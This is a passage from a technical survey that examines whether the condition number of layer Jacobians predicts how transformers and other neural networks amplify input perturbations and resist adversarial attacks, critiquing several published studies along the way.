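The penalty helped against the weaker attack, but κ ranks the networks poorly by robustness. Adversarial training raised κ sevenfold and still gave much higher accuracy under attack. Singh and colleagues found the same combination of higher κ and higher accuracy in all four pairings of two architectures with two image sets. The last row should be read with caution because its accuracy rises with the strength of the attack, which suggests that the network has learned to recognise this particular attack.

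Savostianova and colleagues provide a cleaner test because several of their training methods force κ to exactly 1 in every weight matrix. The table gives accuracy under the strongest single-gradient attack they used on each image set.

| Training | κ of each weight matrix | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unconstrained | 93.3% | 46.4% |
| Cayley SGD | 1 | 95.0% | 45.1% |
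| Projected SGD | 1 | 62.6% | 41.2% |
| Low-rank, half the parameters | 1 | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Low-rank, half the parameters | At most 1.1 | 96.7% | 52.1% |

With κ fixed at 1, accuracy on the digits ranges from 62.6% to 95.8%, so κ can't explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, all three methods with κ = 1 did worse than ordinary training. Savostianova and colleagues got their best results by letting κ rise slightly above 1, which suggests that the details of training matter at least as much as perfect conditioning.

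Accuracy under random noise doesn't consistently follow κ either. Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, trained a two-layer digit classifier with increasing penalties on its first weight matrix. Without a penalty, κ was 43.1 and accuracy under the heaviest noise was 71.9%. A light penalty cut κ to 9.4, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. The two heaviest penalties gave nearly equal κ values, 1.45 and 1.53, but accuracies of 74.3% and 84.3%. Under moderate noise, the unpenalized network was the most accurate.

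The paper's penalty is half the difference between σmax² and the mean squared singular value. Halving every entry of the matrix divides this penalty by four but leaves κ unchanged, so a heavy penalty may help partly by making the weights smaller.

The same ambiguity is greater in the work of Feng and colleagues, whose "condition number constraint" is the sum over layers of log(τ + ‖W‖F²), where τ is a small constant. In a network with 95% of its weights removed, the constraint raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks, from 45.6% to 53.5%. Feng and colleagues also report that κ stayed low during training. But the constraint directly penalises weight size, so we can't tell from these results whether the lower κ caused the improvement.

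Ill-conditioned layers can also make a vulnerable network look robust, by weakening the gradient signal on which gradient-based tests depend.

### Scale and erased directions

The matrices 0.01·I and 100·I both have κ = 1, although the first shrinks every perturbation to a hundredth of its length and the second makes it 100 times as long. Ignoring scale would be reasonable in a linear network, because 100·I would lengthen the signal by the same factor. But a transformer layer can have a Jacobian of 100·I while its output is about as long as its input, so its relative gain is about 100.

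This can happen in a layer with an ordinary design. If the attention sub-block's Jacobian is diag(1, 100) and the MLP sub-block's is diag(100, 1), the layer's Jacobian is 100·I, so the layer has κ = 1 even though each sub-block has κ = 100.

Conversely, a layer that nearly erases a single direction of the residual stream can have a κ in the millions without amplifying anything. This is why Layer C in the previous section ranked first by κ.

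### κ grows with width alone

A matrix of random numbers becomes worse conditioned as it gets wider, even if it stretches changes by the same amount. In 1988, the mathematician Alan Edelman worked out the distribution of κ for large square matrices with independent Gaussian entries. For width n, the probability that κ is below xn approaches

e^(−2/x − 2/x²).

The typical condition number, taken as the geometric mean, is about 4.65n. If the entries have variance 1/n, which keeps the length of a random vector steady on average, the other measures hardly change with width.

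| Width | Typical κ | Typical σmax | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 300 | 2 | 1 |
| 512 | 2,400 | 2 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 19,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 16,384 | 76,000 | 2 | 1 |

For any column of the matrix, only one direction is perpendicular to all n − 1 other columns, so the part of the column that the others can't reproduce is a single random number of size about 1/√n. Each column gives one such number, and the sum of their inverse squares equals the sum of 1/σᵢ² over all singular values. Each inverse square is typically of order n, so the sum is of order n². The smallest singular value dominates the sum and is therefore of order 1/n.

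Edelman's formula also shows that κ varies widely among matrices of the same width. At width 4,096, half of all such matrices have κ below about 15,000, 5% have κ below 5,000, and 8% have κ above 100,000. Two layers drawn from the same distribution could differ twentyfold in κ by chance, while their σmax values would usually differ by less than 1%. Ranking these layers by κ would put them in an essentially random order.

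The condition number κ also depends on the shape of the matrix. For a Gaussian matrix with p rows and q columns, where p is clearly larger than q, κ is close to (√p + √q)/(√p − √q). The first weight matrix in the classifier of Nenov and colleagues has 2,048 rows and 784 columns, so the formula gives 4.25, and they report 4.28 before training. κ is this low because the matrix has many more rows than columns. The Jacobian of a transformer layer is square, so its shape doesn't keep κ low in this way.

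Trained layers aren't Gaussian, and the skip connection can keep κ low. If σmax(R) = s < 1, every singular value of I + R lies between 1 − s and 1 + s, so κ is at most (1 + s)/(1 − s). For s = 0.5, that limit is 3 at any width. The bound no longer applies when s is 1 or more. In that case, a κ in the tens of thousands at width 4,096 may be no higher than Edelman's result predicts for a random Gaussian matrix.

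### Normalisation and the limits of precision

Without the skip connection, normalisation alone can make κ very large. For RMSNorm with equal gains, κ is the inverse of the shrinkage factor ε/(m + ε) from the section on derivatives, so it is about 100,000 for m = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. LayerNorm removes shifts of the mean exactly, so its κ is infinite for any ε.

None of this makes RMSNorm sensitive. *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the numerical stability analysis cited earlier, aimed to bound rounding errors in transformers. The revised version derives the relative gain of RMSNorm, which is exactly 1 when the learned gains are equal. A 1% change in the input then changes the output by at most about 1%, even though the matrix κ of the same operation is 100,000 or more.

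For LayerNorm, relative gain can be used to detect a risk that κ can't. When LayerNorm's learned gains are all equal, relative gain is the length of the input divided by its length after subtracting the mean. If the entries alternate between 99 and 101, this ratio is about 100, because a small relative change in the input is large compared with the differences that LayerNorm keeps. If the entries alternate between −1 and 1, the ratio is 1, but κ is infinite for both inputs.

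Rounding also limits how accurately κ can be computed. If rounding errors change the computed Jacobian by a matrix E, each singular value moves by at most ‖E‖. A shift that is negligible for σmax can be much larger than σmin. For example, if the true singular values are 1 and 10⁻⁹ and rounding contributes an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, the computed κ may be about 17 million instead of a billion.

The unit round-off is the largest relative error from rounding one number. Budzinskiy and colleagues define it as 2^(−μ−1), where μ is the number of stored fraction bits. A κ above roughly the inverse of this, 2^(μ+1), is not worth interpreting.

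| Number format | Fraction bits | Unit round-off | Rough ceiling for κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (FP64) | 52 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 23 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 17 million |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.004 | 256 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, singular values below about one ten-millionth of σmax are rounding noise, so the largest κ that can be measured is about 10⁷. The real limit is stricter because errors accumulate over the many operations that produce each entry of J. The condition numbers near 10⁶ that Fernando and Guitchounts measured in Llama's early layers are within about a factor of ten of 10⁷. TF32 needs particular care because it is less precise, and some GPUs use it to multiply 32-bit matrices when the software allows it. In bfloat16, even a typical random matrix of width 4,096 has a κ far above what the format can resolve.

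### Repairs and their cut-offs

One fix is to discard the smallest singular values and divide σmax by the smallest one that remains, but the result can depend heavily on the cut-off. Suppose layer P has a largest singular value of 10, a smallest of 0.5, and the rest equal to 1. Layer Q has singular values of 2, 0.001, and 0.000001, with the rest equal to 1.

| Keep singular values above | κ of P | κ of Q | Ranked first |
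|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ × σmax | 20 | 2,000,000 | Q |
| 10⁻⁴ × σmax | 20 | 2,000 | Q |
| 10⁻² × σmax | 20 | 2 | P |

P has five times the worst-case gain of Q, but it ranks first by κ only with the strictest cut-off, and κ itself gives no basis for choosing a cut-off.

The pseudo-condition number excludes only singular values that are exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues use it for the curvature matrix and give a good reason: gradient descent effectively doesn't move the parameters along directions with zero curvature. For an input Jacobian, a direction with a singular value of 10⁻⁸ is as harmless as one with a singular value of zero, but the pseudo-condition number is 1 for diag(1, 0) and 100 million for diag(1, 10⁻⁸). Nenov and colleagues point out this jump, and also that any matrix with a single non-zero singular value has a pseudo-condition number of 1. On a computer, rounding usually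 turns exact zeros into tiny non-zero numbers, so the pseudo-condition number still needs a cut-off below which singular values count as zero.

The choice of definition affects published claims too. Feng and colleagues assign an infinite κ to a pruned matrix that has lost rank. Savostianova and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, which ignores zero singular values, so the same matrix can have a κ near 1. With the pseudoinverse, however, κ no longer bounds the relative error, even for a linear map. For example, diag(1, 0) maps the input (0.01, 1) to (0.01, 0). Adding 0.01 to the first coordinate changes the input by 1% and doubles the output, although κ computed with the pseudoinverse is 1.

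Counts of effective directions avoid the problem with tiny singular values, which add almost nothing to the sums used to compute them. But there are several formulas to choose from, and they give very different counts for a matrix with one singular value of 20 and 4,095 equal to 1.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 4,056 |
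| Count used by Chung and Kim | (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ² | 3,767 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ | 123 |

The participation ratio gives large singular values much more weight, so the single outlier strongly affects it. All three also depend on how many singular values go into the sums, which is why Chung and Kim's count could not exceed 32.

These repairs measure how evenly a layer amplifies different directions, but not how much it amplifies them, because multiplying a matrix by 100 leaves every one of them unchanged. σmax divided by the average gain is a simpler measure of this evenness. It needs no cut-off, a tiny singular value barely affects it, and σmax and the average gain are each already useful for ranking layers.

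### Different quantities called a condition number

Saratchandran and Lucey (2026) reduce the condition number of what they call the Jacobian of attention in *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance*. Their Jacobian contains derivatives with respect to the query, key and value weights, not the input, so it describes how the output responds when training changes those weights. Its condition number matters for the same reason as in gradient descent.

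Their theorem bounds this κ by an expression that grows with the κ values of the three weight matrices, so they lower those three values. In the exact version of the method, they add σmax to every singular value of a weight matrix. The new κ is at most 2σmax/(σmax + σmin), which can't exceed 2. For singular values of 4 and 0.01, κ falls from 400 to about 2, but the largest singular value doubles to 8 and the smallest rises to 4.01.

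Increasing σmax raises the limit on how much a layer can amplify input perturbations. Doubling σmax of the value matrix doubles the limit it places on the value term of attention, and doubling σmax of both the query and key matrices quadruples the corresponding limit on attention scores. The layer may respond less strongly than these limits allow, but a lower κ accompanied by a larger σmax gives no reason to expect less amplification.

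In practice, Saratchandran and Lucey avoid the singular value decomposition by adding a fixed 10 to each diagonal entry. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points across five vision transformers, and a small language model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 78.6 to 79.4. These gains are not evidence that the layers became less sensitive to their inputs.

Numerical analysts also define a condition number for functions. The absolute version is σmax of the input Jacobian, and the relative version is the relative gain. Budzinskiy and colleagues use the relative version and also measure errors entry by entry. The entry-by-entry version can be much larger when large numbers nearly cancel. For example, x₁ + x₂ at (1000, −999) equals 1, and changing each input by 0.1% in the worst direction changes the sum by about 2, or 200%.

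The matrix κ does appear in the first version of their analysis, where the bound on rounding error contains both σmax and κ of the matrix that combines the query and key weights. In an experiment on random transformers of width 20, they multiplied this matrix by different constants. Rounding error grew roughly in proportion to the constant with 10 layers and to its square with 20 layers. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its κ, so the experiment confirms that the matrix's scale matters but doesn't test κ.

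| Quantity | Derivatives with respect to | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ of the input Jacobian | The layer's input | σmax/σmin | How unevenly the layer treats input changes |
| κ of the parameter Jacobian | The layer's weights | σmax/σmin | How unevenly the output responds to weight changes |
| Absolute condition number | The layer's input | σmax | Greatest growth in a change's length |
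| Relative condition number | The layer's input | σmax‖x‖/‖f(x)‖ | Greatest growth in a change's relative size |

### When κ is still worth reporting

κ is useful to anyone who wants to run a layer backwards, for instance to reconstruct its input from its output. An error of length 0.01 in the output can become an error of length 10 in the reconstruction if σmin is 0.001. A tiny σmin also shows that the layer has nearly erased some difference between inputs, which matters when studying what information survives. In both cases it is better to report σmax and σmin separately, with the numerical precision and any cut-off, because their ratio conceals which of them is responsible for a high κ.

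A low κ can also be useful when a study doesn't report σmax, because it limits how much a pre-norm sub-block can amplify small changes. When ε is negligible, the Jacobian of such a sub-block maps the sub-block's input vector to itself, so small changes along that vector keep their length. σmin is therefore at most 1, and σmax, which equals κσmin, is at most κ. A sub-block with κ = 3 enlarges no small change more than threefold. The product of the two sub-blocks' κ values likewise limits σmax for the whole layer, but the layer's own κ does not. For example, the layer with Jacobian 100·I has κ = 1 but σmax = 100. A high κ isn't enough to tell whether a sub-block or a layer amplifies small changes.

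## Layer profiles measured in trained language models

The condition numbers near 10⁶ in Llama's early layers come from Fernando and Guitchounts's study of three open models. They computed every layer's Jacobian at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia samples from WikiText-2. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B both have 32 layers of width 4,096, while Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers of width 2,560. They measured OLMo before training, at step 471,000, and at the end of pretraining, step 1.41 million. The untrained and trained checkpoints have the same architecture, so differences between them come from training.

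In Llama, the median condition number κ is about 10⁶ in layers 0 to 4, between 10² and 10³ in layers 5 to 19, and between 10⁵ and 10⁶ in layers 20 to 31. OLMo and Gemma show similar patterns. An appendix to the paper gives a different range, from 84 to 10⁵, without explaining the discrepancy.

### What lies behind the U shape

κ measures how unevenly a layer scales perturbations in different directions, so the U shape doesn't show that the early and late layers amplify most. Separate plots of σmax and σmin in an appendix show that, in every trained model, σmax is fairly stable from the middle layers to the last, while σmin collapses at both ends of the network. Llama's κ therefore rises roughly a thousandfold between the middle and late layers mainly because the late layers shrink perturbations in some directions almost to zero.

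Another of their measurements bounds the typical gain in the late layers. Let r be ‖R‖F/‖J‖F, the size of what a layer adds relative to its whole Jacobian. In Llama, r declines with depth from 0.963 to 0.518. Since I = J − R, the triangle inequality puts the average gain between 1/(1 + r) and 1/(1 − r). For r = 0.518, that is between 0.66 and 2.07, so the layer at most roughly doubles a typical change despite a κ of 10⁵ or more. For r = 0.963, the range is 0.51 to 27, which is too wide to be useful. These bounds may apply only to the mean Jacobian, in which case the gain on individual texts could be higher.

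The evidence of strong amplification is better for the early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts report that the mean Jacobian has a large spectral radius in these layers, meaning that at least one of its eigenvalues has a large absolute value. A matrix's σmax is at least as large as its spectral radius, and the σmax of the mean Jacobian is at most the average σmax of the individual Jacobians, so the early layers must amplify some changes strongly on at least some texts.

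Fernando and Guitchounts took each vector from a run on the whole text but passed it alone through an isolated copy of the layer, so all of these results leave out shifts in the attention weights. This also affects the MLP step. In the full model, attention adds information from other tokens to the vector before the MLP receives it. Without that information, the MLP in the isolated copy receives a different vector, so its derivative is evaluated at a point that the full model never reached.

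The highest κ values may be unreliable because they are close to the 32-bit precision limit. The 1,000 samples are also in dataset order, so many probably come from the same articles, which makes the medians less certain than they would be with 1,000 independent samples.

### Non-normal layers

A normal matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, possibly complex, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A non-normal matrix can stretch an input change by much more than its largest absolute eigenvalue, as in the earlier example with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1).

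The Henrici departure measures how far a matrix is from normal:

δ = √(‖J‖F² − Σ|λᵢ|²)/‖J‖F,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.99 for the example. In Llama it falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. Rearranging the formula shows that the average gain is the root-mean-square size of the eigenvalues divided by √(1 − δ²). Eigenvalues therefore understate typical stretching by a factor of about 2.4 at δ = 0.91 but only 1.13 at δ = 0.47.

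Fernando and Guitchounts also compare the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. Their self-alignment score is 1 if the two sets span the same space. For unrelated directions, it is about 0.016 at width 4,096 and 0.025 at Gemma's width.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
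| OLMo, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

They call the low-scoring layers "near-pure rotators". A pure rotation preserves every length and has κ = 1, so the name doesn't suit layers with κ near 10⁶. A low score means only that the layer changes the direction of the input changes it amplifies most.

The skip connection probably explains why the score rises with depth, although Fernando and Guitchounts say they have ruled this out because R, the Jacobian without the skip connection, scores below about 0.20 in every layer. But they also find that R's share of J shrinks with depth, so the identity matrix, which has a perfect score, makes up more of J.

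About 98% of the mean Jacobians' eigenvalues are complex, which Fernando and Guitchounts interpret as evidence that trained transformers move information through rotations. A matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has a similar share of complex eigenvalues. At width 4,096, it has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex.

### The fall in effective rank

To study the layers together, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians from a given layer through to the last one. They then computed the product's effective rank,

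exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ².

This resembles the entropy-based count in the previous section, but squaring the singular values gives the large ones more weight.

Llama's effective rank falls from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the whole stack, out of a possible 4,096. Gemma's whole stack has an effective rank of 5.9. The effective rank of OLMo's whole stack falls about eightfold with training, from about 326 to about 42. The paper describes OLMo's fall as two orders of magnitude, which matches a comparison of the trained stack with the untrained model's last layer alone (about 4,006), but not with the untrained stack.

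The true fall in effective rank may still be larger than eightfold. For Llama and for OLMo's multi-layer products, the calculation kept only 512 singular values, so the measured effective rank could not exceed 512. The values of 436 and 326 are close enough to this limit that the full matrices could have much higher effective ranks. The trained stacks are far below the limit, so it affects them less.

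Fernando and Guitchounts's effective-rank result for Llama suggests that a few directions account for most of the stack's total response to random changes. It can't establish their conclusion that only about seven of the model's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, because effective rank measures how concentrated the stretching is, not how much the stack erases. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1,000 and 4,095 equal to 1 has an effective rank of 1.06, yet it doesn't shrink any change.

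Golden similarly found a stable rank of about 1 to 3 for the cumulative map in Llama 3.2 3B. Stable rank is ‖J‖F²/σmax², which never exceeds the effective rank defined above, so the two results are compatible. But Golden's detached Jacobians omit part of the model's response to input changes, so his result is only indirect support.

### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether non-normality causes the low effective rank. The Schur decomposition writes each layer's mean Jacobian as

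J = Q(Λ + N)Q*,

where Q is a change to perpendicular, possibly complex, axes and Q* reverses it. Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, and N has non-zero entries only above the diagonal. For the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), Q and Λ are both the identity and N contains just the 10. Setting N to zero leaves the eigenvalues at 1 and removes all the stretching, while doubling N raises σmax from about 10 to about 20.

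They made the same changes to every layer and recomputed the effective rank of the stack.

| Model | N removed | N as trained | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing the non-normal parts, N, raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three trained models but hardly changed it in untrained OLMo. It also lowered the Frobenius norm of the trained stacks by several orders of magnitude, so the non-normal parts cause much of the total amplification in these linearised models. They explain only part of the concentration of stretching, at least in Llama and Gemma, where the effective rank without N is still only 1% to 2% of the width.

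In one control, Fernando and Guitchounts replaced N with Gaussian noise of the same Frobenius norm, and the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. They say that this preserves the eigenvalues, but adding a general random matrix changes them, so the control can't separate the effect of N's structure from the effect of the eigenvalues. Another control kept Λ and N but put them in random axes. Llama's effective rank was 16.5, fairly close to the trained value, while OLMo's rose to 305, so the choice of axes matters much more in OLMo.

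This experiment altered matrices without changing the models themselves, so it doesn't show how the models' answers would change. A product of mean Jacobians isn't the Jacobian for any particular text. The unmodified Llama product gives 7.1 here, close to the earlier 6.7, which suggests the main result also comes from mean Jacobians. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim that this bottleneck limits how many features "any single forward pass" can carry.

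In the same study, Fernando and Guitchounts also examined which coordinates of the residual stream each layer amplifies. The length of column i of J is the factor by which the layer stretches a change in coordinate i alone. They grouped coordinates whose values rise and fall together across texts, then compared coordinates linked to several groups with those linked mostly to one. In trained OLMo, the linking coordinates had significantly longer columns in 24 of 32 layers, compared with none before training. The effect was small, with a median difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in OLMo and an eighth in Llama. In Gemma, the linking coordinates had shorter columns in 13 of 42 layers.

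### Worst-case gain in GPT-2

*Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, a 2025 workshop paper by Vo and Tong, measures σmax directly but calls it the spectral radius, a name that normally refers to eigenvalues. Vo and Tong ran 600 sentences of Shakespeare, each cut to at most 100 tokens, through the 12-layer GPT-2. For each layer, they differentiated the outputs of the attention and MLP steps at the last token, including the normalisation but not the skip connection. The attention step received the whole sentence, so they captured part of its response to changing attention weights, which Fernando and Guitchounts did not.

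σmax was high in the first and last layers and typically between 15 and 45 in layers 2 to 10. With values this large, leaving out the skip connection has little effect on a ranking of sub-blocks, though that still isn't a ranking of whole layers.

Vo and Tong suggest that the first layer has to transform the token vectors strongly before later layers can use them. Another possible reason is that the first layer's input vectors are short, which would make its normalisation more sensitive. Measuring relative gain would help distinguish these explanations.

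Vo and Tong define "eigenvalue decay" as σ₂/σ₁ and report higher values for attention than for the MLP steps. They conclude that attention concentrates its stretching in fewer directions. But under their definition, a higher value means that the amount of stretching in the second direction is closer to that in the first, so the stretching is less concentrated in the top direction. Either the formula differs from what they plotted or the conclusion is backwards, which makes this result harder to use.

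### Sub-blocks and a real perturbation

*Chaos in reason* measured a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The layer measurements gave qualitatively the same results in Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

The MLP step's σmax was above 1 in every layer and rose towards the last ones. Its squared average gain rose too, and exceeded 1 everywhere except in the first few layers. A simple formula comes close to the exact average. For an MLP that computes W₂φ(W₁x), with d inputs and m hidden units,

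(average gain)² ≈ ‖W₁‖F² ‖W₂‖F² × (mean of φ′²)/(dm).

The formula assumes that interactions between different hidden units cancel and that all units have weights of similar size. A corresponding formula for the model's gated MLP tracked the measured values across the whole network, so one can estimate typical gain from weights and activations without computing a Jacobian. Both assumptions were least accurate in the last few layers.

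These derivatives are with respect to the MLP's normalised input. If σmax doubles from one layer to the next while the residual vector also doubles in length, the MLP's response to a fixed change in the residual stream stays about the same. The rise towards the last layers therefore doesn't show that those layers are more sensitive.

A direct test gave a different pattern. The researchers slightly changed one token's vector at the input and followed the change through complete layers. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and shrank in the last ones, although the MLP steps had their highest gains there. In the middle layers, the size of the change was proportional to its initial size (the fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007), as a linear approximation predicts.

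*Chaos in reason* measured σmax for attention over the whole sequence and found it above 1 in every layer. It grew roughly as √n with the number of tokens n, faster than the n^(1/4) that Castin and colleagues usually saw on real text. The paper attributes state-dependent amplification to shifts in the attention weights, because averaging with fixed weights can only mix changes, not amplify them. That holds for each output token separately, but the combined change across the sequence can grow as √n even with fixed weights if many tokens attend to the same one. The observed growth could therefore come from shifts in the weights or from many tokens attending to the same one.

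Very small perturbations can give a misleading profile. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) compared perturbations along different singular directions. Those of size 0.1 grew through the layers roughly in line with the singular values. Those of size 10⁻¹⁰ grew almost alike, even along directions with very different singular values, and reached very large gains in later layers. Rounding can produce this effect, because an error of 10⁻⁷ added to a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁰ gives an apparent gain of about 1,000 whatever the Jacobian is.

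### Coupling and alignment between layers

Whether high gains in separate layers combine depends on their directions. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* compares these directions across more than 30 language models, using Jacobians without the skip connection. For one layer's Jacobian J and another layer's K leading output and input directions, U′ and V′, it computes

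A = U′ᵀJV′.

If the two layers share their leading directions, A is a diagonal matrix of J's leading singular values. The coupling score is 1 minus a ratio, which is the Frobenius norm of the difference between A and that matrix divided by the sum of those singular values.

In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling increased during training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. Across models, average coupling correlated with scores on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard (R² = 0.8) more strongly than parameter count, depth or width did. An earlier version of *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, which used a different score and only models without fine-tuning, found R² = 0.75. It also acknowledges that causes are hard to identify because organisations trained the models differently. Better training might raise both coupling and scores, and neither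 measures robustness to input changes.

Coupling compares one layer's inputs with another's inputs, and outputs with outputs, so a high score doesn't mean that the layers' gains multiply. Two identical layers have perfect coupling, but if each is the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), their product has rows (1, 20) and (0, 1), and the worst-case gain only doubles, from about 10 to about 20. If each layer instead had R = diag(10, 0), its output would lie along its own sensitive direction, and the two layers together would stretch that direction by a factor of 11 × 11 = 121.

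The earlier version of the paper uses the second case to explain why the lengths of token vectors grow roughly exponentially with depth in most models. This explanation assumes that each layer's leading input and output directions coincide. Fernando and Guitchounts found low self-alignment of R, which casts doubt on this assumption, though they used mean Jacobians and a single token.

Fernando and Guitchounts also compared each layer's leading 64 output directions with the next layer's leading 64 input directions. In Llama, the match averaged 1.05 times the level expected for random directions. A single perfectly matched pair among the 64 would double the score, so even Llama's top directions are unlikely to be strongly aligned. Trained OLMo scored twice the random level, which could come from one such pair or from many weak matches. Without the skip connection, OLMo's score was 3.8 times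 the random level, with a peak in layers 6 to 14.

*MSign* (2026) gives a lower bound on a stack's worst-case gain that grows exponentially with depth when aM is greater than 1. Here M is the smallest σmax of any layer, and a is the weakest alignment between one layer's top output direction and the next layer's top input direction, where 1 is perfect alignment. For unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, a is typically about 1/64, so M would have to exceed 64.

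*MSign* reports that alignment tends to increase during training, whereas Farid found that trained Pythia layers compounded less fully than untrained ones. *MSign* focuses on preventing training instability, so its runs may differ from those that produced the released models. Farid's results also show that a layer ranking can depend on the checkpoint. In Pythia-70M, the logarithm of the last layer's relative gain fell from 0.53 to 0.22 by training step 128, then rose along with the values for every other layer. The average over all layers settled early, but individual layers kept changing.

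### Where the profiles agree

| Study | Model | Derivative | Measure | Pattern with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama, OLMo, Gemma | Whole layer with skip connection, one token | κ | High, then low, then high |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama, OLMo, Gemma | Same | σmax | Fairly stable from the middle layers to the last |
| Vo and Tong | GPT-2 | Attention or MLP step with normalisation, no skip connection, last token | σmax | High in the first and last layers, typically 15–45 between |
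| *Chaos in reason* | DeepSeek distilled model, Phi-4-mini | MLP step alone | σmax and squared average gain | Rising towards the last layers |
| *Chaos in reason* | Same | Attention step alone, whole sequence | σmax | Above 1 in every layer |
| *Chaos in reason* | Same | None: a real change to one token's vector | Size of the change | Grows early, levels off, shrinks late |
| *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* | More than 30 models | Attention and MLP steps together, no skip connection, chosen pairs of tokens | Coupling | Strongest between neighbouring layers |

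The best-supported pattern is strong amplification near the input. GPT-2's first layer has a high σmax, Llama's early layers have large spectral radii, and the change tracked in *Chaos in reason* grows fastest in the first few layers. *Chaos in reason* also reports a low average gain for the early MLP steps, but that figure leaves out attention and the normalisation that makes a layer sensitive when residual vectors are short, so it doesn't contradict the pattern.

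Results for the last layers are less consistent. σmax rises at the end of GPT-2 but stays fairly stable in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, though the two studies take different derivatives as well as using different models. *Chaos in reason* describes its late contraction as parallel to the results of Fernando and Guitchounts, but the resemblance is loose. In Llama, the middle layers have the smallest share of eigenvalues with absolute value above 1 (17% to 30%), and the eigenvalues spread out again in the late layers.

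A high σmax in the last layers is compatible with the shrinking perturbation in *Chaos in reason*, because a small change that starts at one token may have little component along the most sensitive direction when it reaches those layers.

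## Layer comparisons tested against attacks

The studies in the previous section profiled layers but did not measure how easily an attack fools the model. Wang and Ruan did both on image classifiers, and Sapenov and Sapenov compared a text classifier's Jacobians on original and attacked sentences. Three other teams trained transformers to have smaller derivatives or weight matrices and then attacked them.

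### An argument from differential equations

Wang and Ruan (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem*, studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their theory starts from the skip connection. Layer k computes

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(xₖ₋₁),

which has the same form as one step of Euler's method for following a differential equation dx/dt = F(x, t). A Cauchy problem asks how the solution of such an equation depends on its starting value, and an attack on the input amounts to a slightly different starting value.

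Let Δ(t) be the difference between two solutions that start a distance of at most ε apart. To first order, dΔ/dt = R(t)Δ, where R is the Jacobian of F, or the layer's Jacobian without the skip connection. The length of Δ therefore grows at a rate of at most σmax(R)‖Δ‖. Integrating from the start t₀ to the end T gives

‖Δ(T)‖ ≤ ε exp(∫σmax(R(t)) dt),

apart from a factor that is close to 1 when ε is small. For a real network, the integral becomes the sum of the layers' σmax(R) values. Wang and Ruan conclude that if network f has a σmax(R) no larger than network g's at every depth, f is the more robust of the two.

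The inequality in the printed theorem points the wrong way, probably by mistake. As printed, the smallest change that fools f is no larger than the smallest change that fools g, which would make f easier to fool, but the proof is for the reverse inequality.

A more serious gap in the proof is that it compares upper bounds on growth, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee less growth. For example, if R = 0.5I in network f and R = −2I in network g, f has the smaller σmax(R) but enlarges every difference, while g shrinks it. Replacing σmax(R) with the largest eigenvalue of (R + Rᵀ)/2, which is 0.5 for f and −2 for g, would give a tighter bound that accounts for shrinkage. The proof also requires both networks to tolerate equally large changes in their final vectors, but separately trained networks generally don't.

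Euler's method is accurate only when each step changes the solution slightly, which here requires σmax(R) to be well below 1. Wang and Ruan measured average σmax(R) values between 6 and 18 in their small networks. For a single coordinate with R = 10, one layer multiplies a difference by 11, while the differential equation multiplies it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Wang and Ruan acknowledge that the approximation needs a deep network and that nobody knows how deep is enough.

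### Eight small networks

To test the theory, Wang and Ruan trained eight networks on CIFAR-10. The networks used vectors of 128 numbers, which kept the Jacobians small enough to compute σmax exactly. Four of the networks use attention, and the other four replace it with a one-dimensional convolution, which mixes each patch only with its neighbours in the sequence. For each network, Wang and Ruan averaged σmax over all layers and 500 images.

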